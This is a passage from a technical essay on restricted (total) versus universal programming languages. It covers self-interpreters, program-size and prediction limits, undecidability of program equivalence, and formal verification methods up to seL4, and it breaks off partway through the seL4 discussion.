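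Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) makes the point with a program that stores up to 5,000 secrets and releases each one only in return for its password. The program is a finite-state machine, so it is far from universal. Dullien wrote it in two ways and imagined an attacker who could change a single bit of its stored data at any moment. In the version that uses linked lists, where each entry contains the location of the next, changing one bit is enough to let the attacker obtain somebody else's secret. For the other version, which uses a plain table, Dullien proves that the changed bit helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra guesses would, at a password with over four billion possible values.

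Both versions do the same job, and the difference between them came from the choice of data structure. Neither is universal, so a rule against universal systems would have allowed both.

Commenters made similar points in a Hacker News discussion of Branwen's catalogue (telekid, 2020). One argued that it is much easier to write a secure interpreter for Brainfuck, a tiny universal language whose only input and output are characters, than a program that safely unpacks ZIP files. File formats that aren't universal can also exhaust a computer's resources. In an XML document, for example, an author can define a name as ten copies of some text, a second name as ten copies of the first, and so on. The ninth name then stands for a billion copies of the text.

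Another commenter thought this was too relaxed, because the program that reads a malicious file often already has access to private data and the internet. That is a good reason to take away access the program doesn't need. Rice's theorem also applies once a format is universal, so no scanner can predict the behaviour of every file. Accidental universality is best taken as a sign that the designers didn't know what their system could do, which gives an inspector a reason to look for other surprises.

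### What the defenders of restriction can answer

In the same discussion, a defender of Dhall replied that guaranteeing that every program stops makes other kinds of analysis possible, and that an analysis has to be possible before it can be practical. This alone doesn't answer matklad's objection. We can find out what a total program returns by running it, but that may take a billion years.

A better reply is that matklad's theorem is about functions, whereas people who check software work with the text of programs. Take the correction step of the Apollo navigation filter, which has nine unknowns. Written in the ordinary way, it contains nested loops of nine passes each, and a tool can multiply these limits to calculate the longest possible running time. If the same correction is run on a universal interpreter with a limit of a billion steps, it still always stops and gives the same answers.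 But the only bound the tool can easily derive from that limit is a billion steps, which is useless if the answer is due within a fortieth of a second, as on Orion's first test flight.

So the useful information is in the limits on the individual loops, and a rule that requires those limits makes programmers write them down. This helps most when the limits are constants. The program with ten nested loops would obviously take too long to be practical. For the program that repeatedly replaces x with 2 to the power x, it is much harder to see that five passes are fine and six are not. Neither program needs a universal language, so for the person checking them, the difference between constant and calculated limits matters more than the difference between LOOP and a universal language.

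matklad partly agrees. The last item on the list of desirable properties is simplicity, and matklad suspects that a ban on recursion and unbounded loops might help there. People can get around the ban, but the trouble of doing so may lead them to look for a simpler solution.

Because Dhall is total, its interpreter can also reduce any expression to a standard form by evaluating everything in it, even inside a function that hasn't received its input yet. Readers can use this to simplify a confusing file automatically. In a language with unrestricted recursion, the same procedure could keep replacing a recursive function with its own definition forever, because the input that determines when the recursion ends is missing.

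In languages for writing proofs, the difference between a program that never stops and one that stops after a billion years is essential. In Agda or Idris, a theorem is a type, and a program of that type is a proof of the theorem. The compiler checks that the program has the right type, and usually nobody runs it. If endless recursion were allowed, the definition "x = x" could have any type, including the type for "0 equals 1", and the compiler would accept it as a proof. A total program is a valid proof even if it would take a billion years to run.

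## What a restricted language gives up

Mathematicians have proved several limits on total languages, in which every program is guaranteed to stop. A total language can't express an interpreter for itself. Some functions need enormously longer programs in it than in a universal language, and no program in it can learn to predict every sequence that the language can generate. The proofs allow unlimited time and memory, so they don't show how much these limits matter in practice.

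### Why a total language cannot interpret itself

Every total language leaves out the function that runs program number n on the input n and adds one. An interpreter for the language is a function eval(e, n) that runs program number e on the input n and returns the result. If the language could express eval, it could also express the missing function:

- d(n) = eval(n, n) + 1

Given its own number, d would have to return one more than it returns, so the language can't express eval.

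In a universal language, the same definition causes no contradiction, because d never returns a result when given its own number. d calls the interpreter, which runs d on that number, so d calls the interpreter again, and so on for ever.

The missing interpreter stops on every program of the total language, but as McBride points out, nobody can prove this inside the language. Proving it takes a stronger total language, as Turner noted. For System T, the French logician Jean-Yves Girard's System F is strong enough.

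### A self-interpreter that avoids the contradiction

Many computer scientists took this argument to rule out self-interpreters for every total language. In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) then presented a self-interpreter for Fω, an extension of System F in which every program still stops.

Their interpreter works on typed codes. The code of a function from numbers to numbers has its own type, roughly "code of a function from numbers to numbers", and is not a number. Given the code of the function that adds one, the interpreter returns that function, which the program can then apply to 7 to get 8. But the definition of d uses n twice, once as a program's code and once as that program's input. The function that adds one accepts numbers, not codes, so Fω's type checker rejects the definition of d and the contradiction doesn't arise.

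This doesn't refute the argument about eval, which assumes that a program can take its own code as input, but it does show that "self-interpreter" can mean much less than people expect. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) found that practically any total language with numbers and pairs has one by the same definition. A program's code can be a pair containing a number that identifies the program and the program's fully evaluated form. The "interpreter" returns the second item. Bauer admitted to abusing the definition, and said that the interpreter for Fω has a good structure that this one lacks. He also confirmed that System T has no self-interpreter if the codes are plain numbers.

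A typical interpreter takes a program as text, checks its types, and returns either a result or an error message. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, proved that no such interpreter for Fω can be written in Fω itself. The codes of all programs have the same type, whether or not the programs make sense, so type checking does not prevent a program from receiving its own code. The proof also assumes that the language can combine the codes of a function and its input into the code of a single program, which is little more than pasting two pieces of text together.

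Recovering a program from its code also differs from working out the program's result. Brown and Palsberg (2017), in *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, built an interpreter that works out the result and returns its code. The language they used for it adds recursive types, the feature that allowed Turner's "silly" program to run for ever.

### What a step limit recovers

A total language can still express an interpreter for itself that stops when its fuel runs out. *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* (Greg Brown, 2024) describes one for System T, written in System T. It takes an amount of fuel and a program's code, and returns the code of the fully evaluated program if the fuel is sufficient. System T's only data types are numbers and functions, so the interpreter is large. Even a condensed version is 336 kilobytes, while the Idris program that generates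 it is 75 kilobytes.

System T can't calculate, for every System T program, how much fuel is enough. If it could, passing the answer to Brown's interpreter would give the complete interpreter that Bauer proved impossible.

This loss is small in practice. With a limit as high as matklad's 2 to the power 2ⁿ, an interpreter fails only on programs that nobody could have run to the end anyway.

A universal language can express its own complete interpreter, but that interpreter is useless for modelling a system as powerful as the one running it. Suppose two bargaining programs each choose an offer by first running the other to see what it will offer. If both are written in a universal language and have no step limit, the first runs the second, which runs a copy of the first, and neither ever makes an offer. They need a step limit and a default offer for when it runs out, and with those they could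 be written in LOOP instead. A program that tries to predict its own next action by running itself gets stuck in the same way.

A system can often study its counterpart's program text, or its own, and prove something about it instead of running the counterpart. A restricted language still allows this, since a LOOP program can contain a copy of its own text.

### Blum's theorem on length

In *On the Size of Machines* (1967), Manuel Blum proved that a total language can make programs longer by more than any computable amount. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some function g has a program of length m in a universal language, while its shortest program in the total language is longer than f(m).

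For LOOP there is a simple proof, which uses the same trick as d. List the LOOP programs that turn one number into another as g0, g1, g2 and so on, choose a large number N, and define h as follows:

- h(x) = gₓ(x) + 1, if the program gₓ has at most N characters
- h(x) = 0 otherwise

Every LOOP program with at most N characters gives a different answer from h when its input is its own number, so any LOOP program for h has more than N characters. Such a program exists, because h is 0 for all but finitely many inputs and the program can look up the exceptions in a table.

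A Python program for h needs only a LOOP interpreter, a few lines that find program number x and count its characters, and the number N. Suppose everything except N takes 10,000 characters. If N is 10^20,000, it adds only nine characters, as "10**20000". So a Python program of about 10,000 characters computes a function for which every LOOP program has more than 10^20,000 characters. If f grows faster, the Python program can use f to calculate a large enough N.

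Blum's speed-up theorem, which people sometimes confuse with this result, appeared a few months earlier and concerns running time. It shows that some computable functions have no fastest program, or even a nearly fastest one. For instance, there is a function such that, for any program that computes it, another program takes only about the logarithm of that program's number of steps on all but finitely many inputs. The theorem holds within a single universal language, so the lack of a fastest program doesn't come from restricting the language.

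### Do useful programs get longer?

Very weak languages can make some programs much longer and harder to read. Basic regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns in text, can describe only what a finite-state machine can recognise. In *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, Veldhuizen (2006) gives an expression for strings with an even number of b's and an odd number of a's. It takes almost 70 characters and is practically unreadable, though a program that counts the letters would be trivial. Veldhuizen adds that some patterns can be written as regular expressions, but only ones 10^100 times longer than C programs that recognise the same patterns.

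LOOP is different, because of the step-bound theorem. If a Python program always finishes within 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps on inputs of size n, a LOOP program for the same function can consist of a step-limited Python interpreter, the text of the Python program and the formula for the limit. The interpreter and the formula add the same length whatever the Python program is, which may be a lot, as the size of Brown's interpreter suggests, but not 10^20,000 characters. So an astronomical gap in length can arise only for functions whose short programs run for longer than anyone could wait. The function h is one of these, since computing it may require running LOOP programs that repeatedly replace x with 2 to the power x.

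This kind of LOOP program is no easier to check than the Python program inside it. To get the benefits of the restriction, a programmer has to rewrite the program with suitable loops, which can be hard. Veldhuizen explains that if each step of the rewriting provably preserves what the program computes, and the finished program is in a language where every program stops, the steps together prove that the original program stops. Rewriting is therefore at least as hard as finding such a proof, and no automatic method can do it for every program that stops. For example, someone who replaces the open-ended loop in Euclid's algorithm with a counted one has to know that the count is large enough. Veldhuizen suspects that programmers mind rewriting less than writing proofs, because they may enjoy it as a puzzle.

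There is only weak evidence that restricted languages make the functions people use longer to write, at least if the language is as strong as LOOP. Turner's versions of sorting and raising to a power are about as short as the usual ones. Bird's prime-number program is a better example of added length, because it needs a proof much longer than the program itself, but using Euclid's cruder bound makes that proof unnecessary.

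*Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) identifies a case in mathematics where the difference in length matters. Gregory Chaitin proved that, for any consistent set of axioms of a suitable kind, there is a length L such that the axioms cannot prove of any particular number that every program printing it is longer than L. If they did prove this of some number, a program could search through the theorems until it found one of this form, then print the number in it. That program only has to contain the axioms, the search procedure and L, so for a large enough L it is shorter than L, which contradicts the theorem it found.

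The program must be short for the argument to work, and it is short because it doesn't specify how long the search will take. We know the search ends only because we assumed there was a theorem to find. If the program had to include a proof that it stops, it might be too long.

### The sequence that a predictor always gets wrong

A predictor takes the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next symbol. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

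For any predictor, one can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong by choosing, at each step, the symbol it doesn't guess. For example, a predictor might guess whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guess 0 if they are equal. It first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. The two are now equal, so it guesses 0 and the next symbol is 1. The result is 101010..., a simple alternating pattern that the predictor gets wrong at every step.

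If the predictor is primitive recursive, so is the sequence, because a bounded loop can produce the first n symbols by calling the predictor n times. So no primitive recursive predictor learns every primitive recursive sequence. The same argument applies to System T and any other total language that can express this loop.

A stronger predictor can learn all the primitive recursive sequences. It uses a list of the LOOP programs that generate sequences of 0s and 1s. At each turn, it finds the first program on the list that agrees with everything seen so far and guesses that program's next symbol. It always finds one, because for any finite string, some LOOP program stores that string in a table and outputs it. Each wrong guess eliminates a program. If the tenth program generates the true sequence, only the nine before it can be eliminated, so the predictor makes at most nine mistakes.

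This predictor has to run arbitrary LOOP programs to completion, so LOOP can't express it. System T can, but no predictor in System T learns every sequence that System T can generate. A universal language doesn't remove this limit. A predictor whose list contained every program in such a language would eventually wait forever for the next symbol from a program that had stopped producing any. The contrary sequence exists for every computable predictor, so even Turing-complete systems can't achieve the unlimited learning that Waser thought required Turing completeness.

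Letting the predictor guess at random doesn't change this much. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that one can calculate the probability of each guess and always make the next symbol the one the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a predictor with a short program could at least learn every sequence that has a short program. He measured program length in bits and allowed the predictor unlimited time and data.

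A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. But Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself be about n bits long or longer. For any predictor, a short loop can run it and output the opposite of each guess, which produces a sequence the predictor always gets wrong. If the loop takes 200 bits and the predictor takes 5,000, that sequence has a 5,200-bit program. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to 10,000 bits must therefore be longer than 9,800 bits.

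This is not a severe demand in itself, since 10,000 bits is little more than a kilobyte. Legg also proved that predictors only slightly longer than n bits are enough. The one he describes contains the exact number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have produced the next symbol, so it never waits for the others. But no algorithm can calculate this number for every n, so although the predictor exists, nobody has a general way to build it.

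More strikingly, he shows that for any consistent set of axioms rich enough to express such claims, once n is large enough, nobody can use them to prove that a particular program learns every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. The argument resembles Chaitin's. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then output the predictor named in it. The short program would need only the axioms, some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes few digits to write. It would therefore describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which the theorem on complexity rules out.

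Legg estimates, without showing the calculation, that for reasonable choices this happens once n is around 1,000. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He also concludes that the same limits apply to reinforcement learners, which must predict the rewards they learn from.

### Learning what anyone could compute

That conclusion depends on requiring the predictor to learn every sequence that a short program can generate, including those whose programs take extremely long to compute each symbol. Legg also shows that prediction is much easier without those sequences. After seeing n symbols, his predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It then finds the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the symbols seen so far, and predicts that program's next symbol.

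The predictor learns any sequence for which some program, for all large enough n, produces the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Each program earlier in the order eventually disagrees with the sequence or runs out of time, and the predictor then settles on a correct one. With a larger limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the predictor can learn more sequences. Both versions are short and proven to work, and they can be written in LOOP because they use only bounded loops. For each version, there is still a sequence that contradicts its predictions, but computing that sequence takes more steps than the limit allows.

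So neither the restriction to LOOP nor the limit on proof stops a predictor from eventually learning every sequence that anyone could feasibly generate. But after 100 symbols, the version with the smaller limit may need more than 10^60 steps for a single guess. Legg suggests also limiting the predictor's resources and asking how quickly it learns, but he expects that to be much harder to analyse.

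The contrary sequence also matters in practice, when resources are limited. Reversing a guess takes almost no computation, so generating a sequence that defeats a predictor takes hardly more work per symbol than running the predictor. Suppose one program tries to guess whether another will choose 0 or 1. If the second program has a copy of the first and enough time to run it, it can win every round, whatever languages the two are written in. If the first program instead guesses by tossing a coin, it wins half the rounds on average, however much computing power the second has.

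## Which questions a restriction makes answerable, and at what cost

A total language gives up universality, but it settles the halting question for all its programs, because they all stop. Any question about what a program does on a particular input can then be answered by running it. For example, to learn whether a program returns an even number on the input 12, we run it on 12 and look at the result. In a universal language this may fail, because the run may never end.

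People who check software mostly want to know how it behaves on every input, such as whether a controller ever sends a dangerous command or whether a new version of a program always gives the same results as the old one. A total language doesn't make such questions answerable in general.

### A program that may or may not always return zero

Take any Turing machine M, start it on a blank tape, and define a function f:

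- f(n) = 1, if M halts within n steps
- f(n) = 0 otherwise

A LOOP program can compute f, because simulating n steps of a Turing machine takes only a bounded loop, as in the proof of the step-bound theorem. If M halts after 5,000 steps, f(n) is 0 for n up to 4,999 and 1 from then on. If M never halts, f(n) is always 0. If an algorithm could decide, for every LOOP program, whether it always returns 0, we could solve the halting problem by applying the algorithm to the program for f. The halting problem is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

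We can try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If f(n) is ever 1, we will eventually find out, but if it is always 0, we will keep trying forever. Whoever checks the program now has to do the unlimited search that was removed from it.

The same thing can happen with a safety question. Suppose that in second n, a heater's controller chooses the setting 100 if f(n) is 0 and 5,000 if f(n) is 1. Computing each setting takes a finite amount of work, so the controller can be written in a total language, but no general method can determine whether a controller of this kind will ever choose 5,000. Nor can any algorithm decide whether two LOOP programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same result on every input. If one could, we could use it to find out whether f ever returns 1, by comparing the program for f with one that always returns 0.

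It is tempting to blame the enormous functions that LOOP can compute, but they aren't the cause. Beck, in *Zur Entscheidbarkeit der funktionalen Äquivalenz* (1975), proved that equivalence is undecidable even for formulas that contain no loops, only addition, multiplication and a subtraction that gives 0 instead of a negative number. If p and q are polynomials, such as x² and 2(y + 1)², consider the formula

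- 1 − ((p − q) + (q − p))

With this kind of subtraction, the formula gives 1 when p equals q and 0 when they differ. So it is 0 for all inputs exactly when p = q has no solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every polynomial equation. The equation x² = 2(y + 1)² has no solution because the square root of 2 is irrational, but nobody could establish that by trying values of x and y.

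### Weaker languages and what one can decide about them

Equivalence does become decidable if the language is weak enough:

| Programs | Do they stop? | Result on one given input | Equivalence of two programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal language | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| System T | always | decidable | undecidable |
| LOOP, loops nested two deep or more | always | decidable | undecidable |
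| LOOP, no loop inside another | always | decidable | decidable |
| Finite-state machines | always | decidable | decidable |

The depth of nesting also limits running time. In *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), Meyer and Ritchie proved that an upper limit can be read from a LOOP program's text. If the program has k instructions and no loop is inside another, the number of steps is at most 2^k times the largest input (as long as that isn't 0). If loops are nested two deep, the limit is found by setting x to the largest input and replacing x with 2^x k times. They admitted that such limits soon become useless, which is also matklad's objection. They wrote that a program whose only limit is the one for seven nested loops "might just as well contain an infinite loop".

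The limit can also be far too high. A program that sets T to 0 and then repeats something T times takes one step, whatever is inside the loop. A tool could detect this pattern, but Meyer and Ritchie proved that, for programs with loops nested three deep or more, no algorithm can always determine whether a program is faster than its nesting suggests.

In *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs*, Tsichritzis (1970) showed that equivalence has a "barrier of unsolvability" between depth one and depth two. It is decidable at depth one because such programs can do little more than add. Beck showed how to translate them into Presburger arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication and has had a decision procedure since about 1930. The translation still works if programs may also subtract one in a single instruction. If they may also add two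 variables in a single instruction, equivalence becomes undecidable again, because repeating "z := z + x" y times multiplies x by y, which brings back the polynomial equations.

Unfortunately for engineers, equivalence of LOOP programs becomes undecidable at depth two, the same depth at which LOOP becomes strong enough for every practical function. A depth-one program can't even multiply two inputs, because its results grow only in proportion to the largest input. Meyer and Ritchie proved that depth-two programs can compute everything that any LOOP program computes in a number of steps bounded by a fixed number of repeated exponentials, which easily covers matklad's limit of 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps.

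Beck describes a way around this. A procedure puts all LOOP programs in a fixed order, runs them on more and more inputs, and adds a program to a list once it has given a different result from every earlier program. The list eventually includes exactly one program for each primitive recursive function. In the new language, a program is just a position on this list. The language can express everything LOOP can, and two of its programs are equivalent only if they are the same number. But nobody could use it, because translating an ordinary LOOP program into its number would require a test for equivalence between LOOP programs, and no such test exists. Beck calls languages like this somewhat pathological.

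A simple test for whether two finite-state machines are equivalent is to run both on the same input and keep track of the pair of states they are in. Two machines with 2 and 4 states have only 8 possible pairs, so we can follow every symbol from every pair we reach until no new pairs turn up. The machines are equivalent if they never reach a pair in which one would accept and the other reject. For instance, suppose one machine switches between two states to tell whether a string has even length, and another counts symbols in a cycle of four and accepts at 0 and 2. They reach four of the eight pairs and agree in all of them, so they are equivalent.

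### Decidable questions that nobody can answer

Real programs store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so all these questions are decidable for them in principle. *Halting problem*, a programmer's note, describes a hypothetical processor with only 40 bits of storage, and so 2⁴⁰ possible states, about 1.1 trillion. A program that has run on it for more than 2⁴⁰ steps must have repeated a state and will never stop, so we can decide whether any program stops by running it for that long. At ten billion steps a second, this takes less than two minutes.

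Each extra bit doubles the time, and with 60 bits the test takes almost four years. At the same speed, trying all 2¹²⁸ inputs of a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers would take about 10²¹ years. The Apollo computer's erasable memory had 2,048 words with 15 bits of data each, or 30,720 bits, so it could be in 2^30,720 states, about 10^9,247.

Better methods than trying everything often exist, and engineers use them to verify multiplying circuits. But for some questions, no method is fast on every program. For example, we can decide whether a Turing machine accepts an input of n symbols within 2ⁿ steps by running it for 2ⁿ steps. *A decidable language that is not in P* (Hadzilacos, 2025) gives a short proof that no algorithm can always decide this in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of n, such as n³.

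The proof adapts the one for the halting problem. Suppose a polynomial-time method exists. We could then build a machine D that reads the text of any machine, uses the method to find out whether that machine accepts its own text within the limit of 2ⁿ steps, and does the opposite. D also runs in polynomial time, so it finishes within the limit on its own text if that text is long enough, and we can lengthen the text by adding states that D never enters. D then accepts its own text within the limit if and only if it doesn't, which is impossible.

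*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* puts a similar result more strongly: nobody can know what a program will do faster than by running it. This is right in the sense that no faster method works for all programs, but some programs are easy to predict. If a loop adds 1 to a counter a trillion times, we can see the result without running it. The essay also points out that the argument applies equally to total languages, and concludes that restricting programs to such languages doesn't make verification any easier. This conclusion is also about the hardest programs in the language, and doesn't show how hard it is to check the programs people write.

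*Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, by Stockmeyer and Meyer, shows how bad the hardest cases can be. It concerns a simple logic for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. Logicians have known since about 1960 how to decide whether any such statement is true, by a method closely connected with finite-state machines. Yet any circuit that gives the right answer for every statement of up to 610 symbols, roughly the length of this paragraph, must have more than 10¹²⁵ gates, which is more than the number of protons that could be packed into the known universe.

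### Small descriptions of large systems

A verifier usually receives a short description of a system rather than a list of its states. *Complexity Results for Model Checking* (Cheng, 1995) compares the two cases for the task of deciding whether a system satisfies a statement about the order of events, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". If the verifier has a list of all the states and the steps between them, and the statement is in CTL, a widely used logic, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time.

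A list of all a system's states is often too long to store, however. Engineers often describe systems with many parts working at once as Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold tokens, with rules for when tokens may move. A net with 100 places and at most one token in each fits on a few pages but can have 2¹⁰⁰ states. Cheng proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for nets with a fixed limit on the tokens in each place. A computer can solve it with memory that grows only as a power of the length of the description, but it is as hard as any problem solvable in that much memory. The known methods can take exponentially long.

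*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* shows that programs without loops or recursion can be just as hard, using functions whose inputs are only true or false. The first function calls the second twice, once with "true" and once with "false", and combines the two answers with "and" or "or". The second does the same with the third, also passing along the value it received, and so on. After 100 such functions, the last one has to run 2¹⁰⁰ times, which would take about four trillion years at ten billion calls a second. Such programs obey Holzmann's rules on loops and recursion for flight software. They need little memory because their chain of calls is never more than about 100 deep, but working out their results is again PSPACE-complete in general.

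Recursion makes programs harder to verify. According to *The Complexity of Finite Memory Programs with Recursion*, if a program has a fixed number of finite variables but can call itself, deciding whether it accepts any input takes at least exponential time. With a sufficiently elaborate way of passing parameters, even halting becomes undecidable, because the stack of unfinished calls can grow without limit. This is another reason for Holzmann's ban on recursion, besides the risk of running out of memory.

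If a time limit is strict enough, it can be decidable whether a Turing machine stays within it on every input. Gajser (2015) considers whether a one-tape machine takes at most Cn + D steps on every input of length n, for all n, where C and D are fixed numbers. This problem is decidable but co-NP-complete. If a machine breaks the limit, there is fairly short evidence that it does, but every known method of finding that evidence can take exponential time.

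### A loop invariant

Verifiers can't try every case, so they look for an argument that covers them all. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the usual method to Turing, who proposed in 1949 that programmers write assertions about a program for someone else to check one at a time. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made the method precise. He attached a statement to each connection between commands and required a proof that if the statement before a command is true, the statement after it will be true too.

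For a loop, the important statement is the invariant, which is true before the first pass and remains true after every pass. One of Floyd's examples adds up the numbers a[1] to a[n]:

```
i := 1
s := 0
while i ≤ n:
    s := s + a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

Filliâtre, in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, gives a version for Why3, a program that checks such proofs. The invariant is that s is the sum of the numbers before a[i], and that i is between 1 and n + 1. The proof has four parts:

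- At the start, i is 1 and s is 0. There are no numbers before a[1], so their sum is 0 and the invariant is true.
- Suppose the invariant is true and i ≤ n. The pass adds a[i] to s and then raises i by one, so s is again the sum of the numbers before a[i], and i is still at most n + 1.
- The loop ends when i is greater than n. Since i is at most n + 1, it must be exactly n + 1, so s is the sum of a[1] to a[n].
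- The loop does end, because n − i goes down by one on every pass and the loop stops once it is negative.

For 1,000 numbers of 64 bits each there are 2^64,000 possible inputs, and these few lines cover all of them. The proof treats s as a number of any size, so on a real computer the programmer must also prove that the total fits in the space reserved for it.

If the program used "repeat n times" instead of "while i ≤ n", the last part of the proof would be unnecessary and the other three would stay the same. That last part is the easiest one here, but for some programs, such as Bird's program for the primes, proving that they stop is the hard part.

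Someone still has to find the invariant, because no algorithm can find a checkable proof for every correct program, even in LOOP. If one could, we could run it on the claim that a LOOP program f always returns 0 while also testing f on 0, 1, 2 and so on. We would eventually find either a proof or a counterexample, and so could decide whether any given LOOP program always returns 0, which is known to be undecidable.

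A program can also be short, certain to stop and very hard to prove correct. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives an example of about ten lines in which every loop counts down, so it always stops. Given an even number greater than 2, the program looks for two primes that add up to it and crashes if there are none. Proving that it never crashes means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which had been unproven for about 270 years when the essay appeared. The primality test and each line of the loop that uses it are easy to verify separately, but this doesn't help to verify the whole program. The essay argues that we might not have recognised the difficulty if Goldbach had never made his conjecture. The warning is fair, but programmers usually know some reason why their program should work, and a proof can start from that.

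### Approximations that may answer "don't know"

A tool can avoid the need for a clever invariant by tracking less information. Consider a program that loops forever, halving x when it is even and adding 1 when it is odd. If x can be any whole number, the program has infinitely many states. If the tool records only whether x is even or odd, just a few states remain, and it can check them all. It finds that x is always even after the program adds 1. After halving, x may be even or odd, since 8 becomes 4 but 6 becomes 3, so the tool has to report "unknown" there.

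This is called abstraction, and type checking is the most familiar kind. A compiler can reject an attempt to multiply x by y using only the information that x is a number and y is text. With a well-designed abstraction, a tool never approves a faulty program, but it can raise false alarms. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, and a program sets y to x and then divides by x − y + 1. The divisor is always 1. But a tool that keeps only a separate range for each variable records that x and y are each between 0 and 10, not that they are equal. It therefore calculates that the divisor could be anything from −9 to 11 and warns of a possible division by zero.

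The tool could avoid this mistake by recording that x and y are equal. But *On the complexity of flow-sensitive dataflow analyses* proves that analyses are PSPACE-hard in general if their precision depends on such relations between variables, so designers often accept some false alarms to get an answer in reasonable time.

Abstraction can make an undecidable question decidable. *Tight Polynomial Worst-Case Bounds for Loop Programs* (2019) describes a variant of LOOP in which "repeat X times" means "repeat at most X times" and the program may take either branch of an "if". It is then decidable whether the numbers in a program grow no faster than some polynomial. The looser program can do everything the original can and more, so any polynomial bound on its numbers also holds for the original. If the looser program has no such bound, the original may still have one.

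### Proofs supplied with the program

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A programmer can supply a proof along with the program, and the recipient can run a small checker that goes through it line by line. The checker doesn't need a record of how the programmer found the proof, and its work grows with the length of the proof, not with the number of possible inputs. In Floyd's example, the programmer supplies the invariant and Why3 tries to fill in the rest of the proof.

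Some true statements may have no proof of reasonable length, even if they are built only from "and", "or" and "not". Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that a proof system with short proofs for every true statement of this kind exists only if two classes of problems, NP and co-NP, are the same, which most researchers doubt.

According to *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, people who use this method write the program and its proof together, and often simplify the program severely to finish the proof. Much of the effort goes into this work. A restricted language imposes in advance some of the simplification that a programmer using a universal language has to choose.

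### Proving things about programs in universal languages

Floyd's program has a complete proof that it works, even though it uses a "while" loop, the kind of loop that makes a language universal. This is possible because undecidability only rules out a single method that works for every program.

The effort needed to prove whether a program stops varies enormously. Euclid's algorithm is easy, because the remainder shrinks each time. *Computability and complexity* describes another simple program, which searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, and stops only if it finds a solution. A solution would be a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians worked on the theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and his extremely complicated proof established that the program never stops.

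The usual axioms of mathematics aren't enough to settle whether some programs halt. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a Turing machine that never halts if a certain theory stronger than standard set theory is consistent. The standard axioms, if consistent, can't prove that it never halts. Stefan O'Rear soon built a smaller machine, which halts only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms themselves. It has 1,919 states, and *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* compares it to a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. Rewriting the machine in a total language would not help. If M is O'Rear's machine, the LOOP program for f stops on every input. If the axioms are consistent, the program always returns 0, but the axioms can't prove that it always returns 0.

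Nobody needs that program for anything practical, and engineers have proved far longer ones correct, including an operating-system kernel written in C.

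## Verified systems and restricted languages in use

The seL4 developers wrote their kernel in a universal language and guided the proof by hand. Other developers have restricted the language so that a tool can check every program automatically. The two approaches differ in how much human work they require and which mistakes they miss.

### seL4: a universal language and proof by hand

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one mistake in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is a microkernel, or minimal kernel. It isolates programs from one another, shares out processor time and passes messages, while device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (Klein et al., 2010) describes the first verified version, which had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

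The programmers kept to a subset of C. They could not use "goto", call a function through a pointer or take the address of a local variable, because these features complicate proofs. None of the rules forbids loops or recursion, so the subset is as universal as C. The team also simplified the kernel's design. The verified kernel runs on a single processor and responds to interrupts only at a few chosen points in its own code. Each program has to supply the memory for the kernel operations it requests, so the kernel can't run out.

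The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one specifies what each operation does but leaves some choices open, such as which ready thread (a running piece of a program) the scheduler picks. The second is more detailed and specifies how the scheduler searches its priority queues for a thread. It began as a working prototype in Haskell. The third is the C code.

To prove that the detailed version follows the abstract one, the team first defined when the two versions' states match. For the scheduler, they match if the queues contain exactly the threads that are ready. The team then proved that whenever the detailed version takes a step from a matching state, the abstract version allows a step that makes them match again. If the queues contain threads A, B and C and the detailed version picks B, the abstract version could also have picked B. A similar proof links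 the C code to the detailed version, so the C code never does anything the abstract version doesn't allow. People guided the proof, and the program Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

Most of the work went into invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the proof linking the first two descriptions. The team proved about 80 invariants, for example that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Each invariant about a data structure must remain true after every kernel operation, even operations that have nothing to do with that structure.

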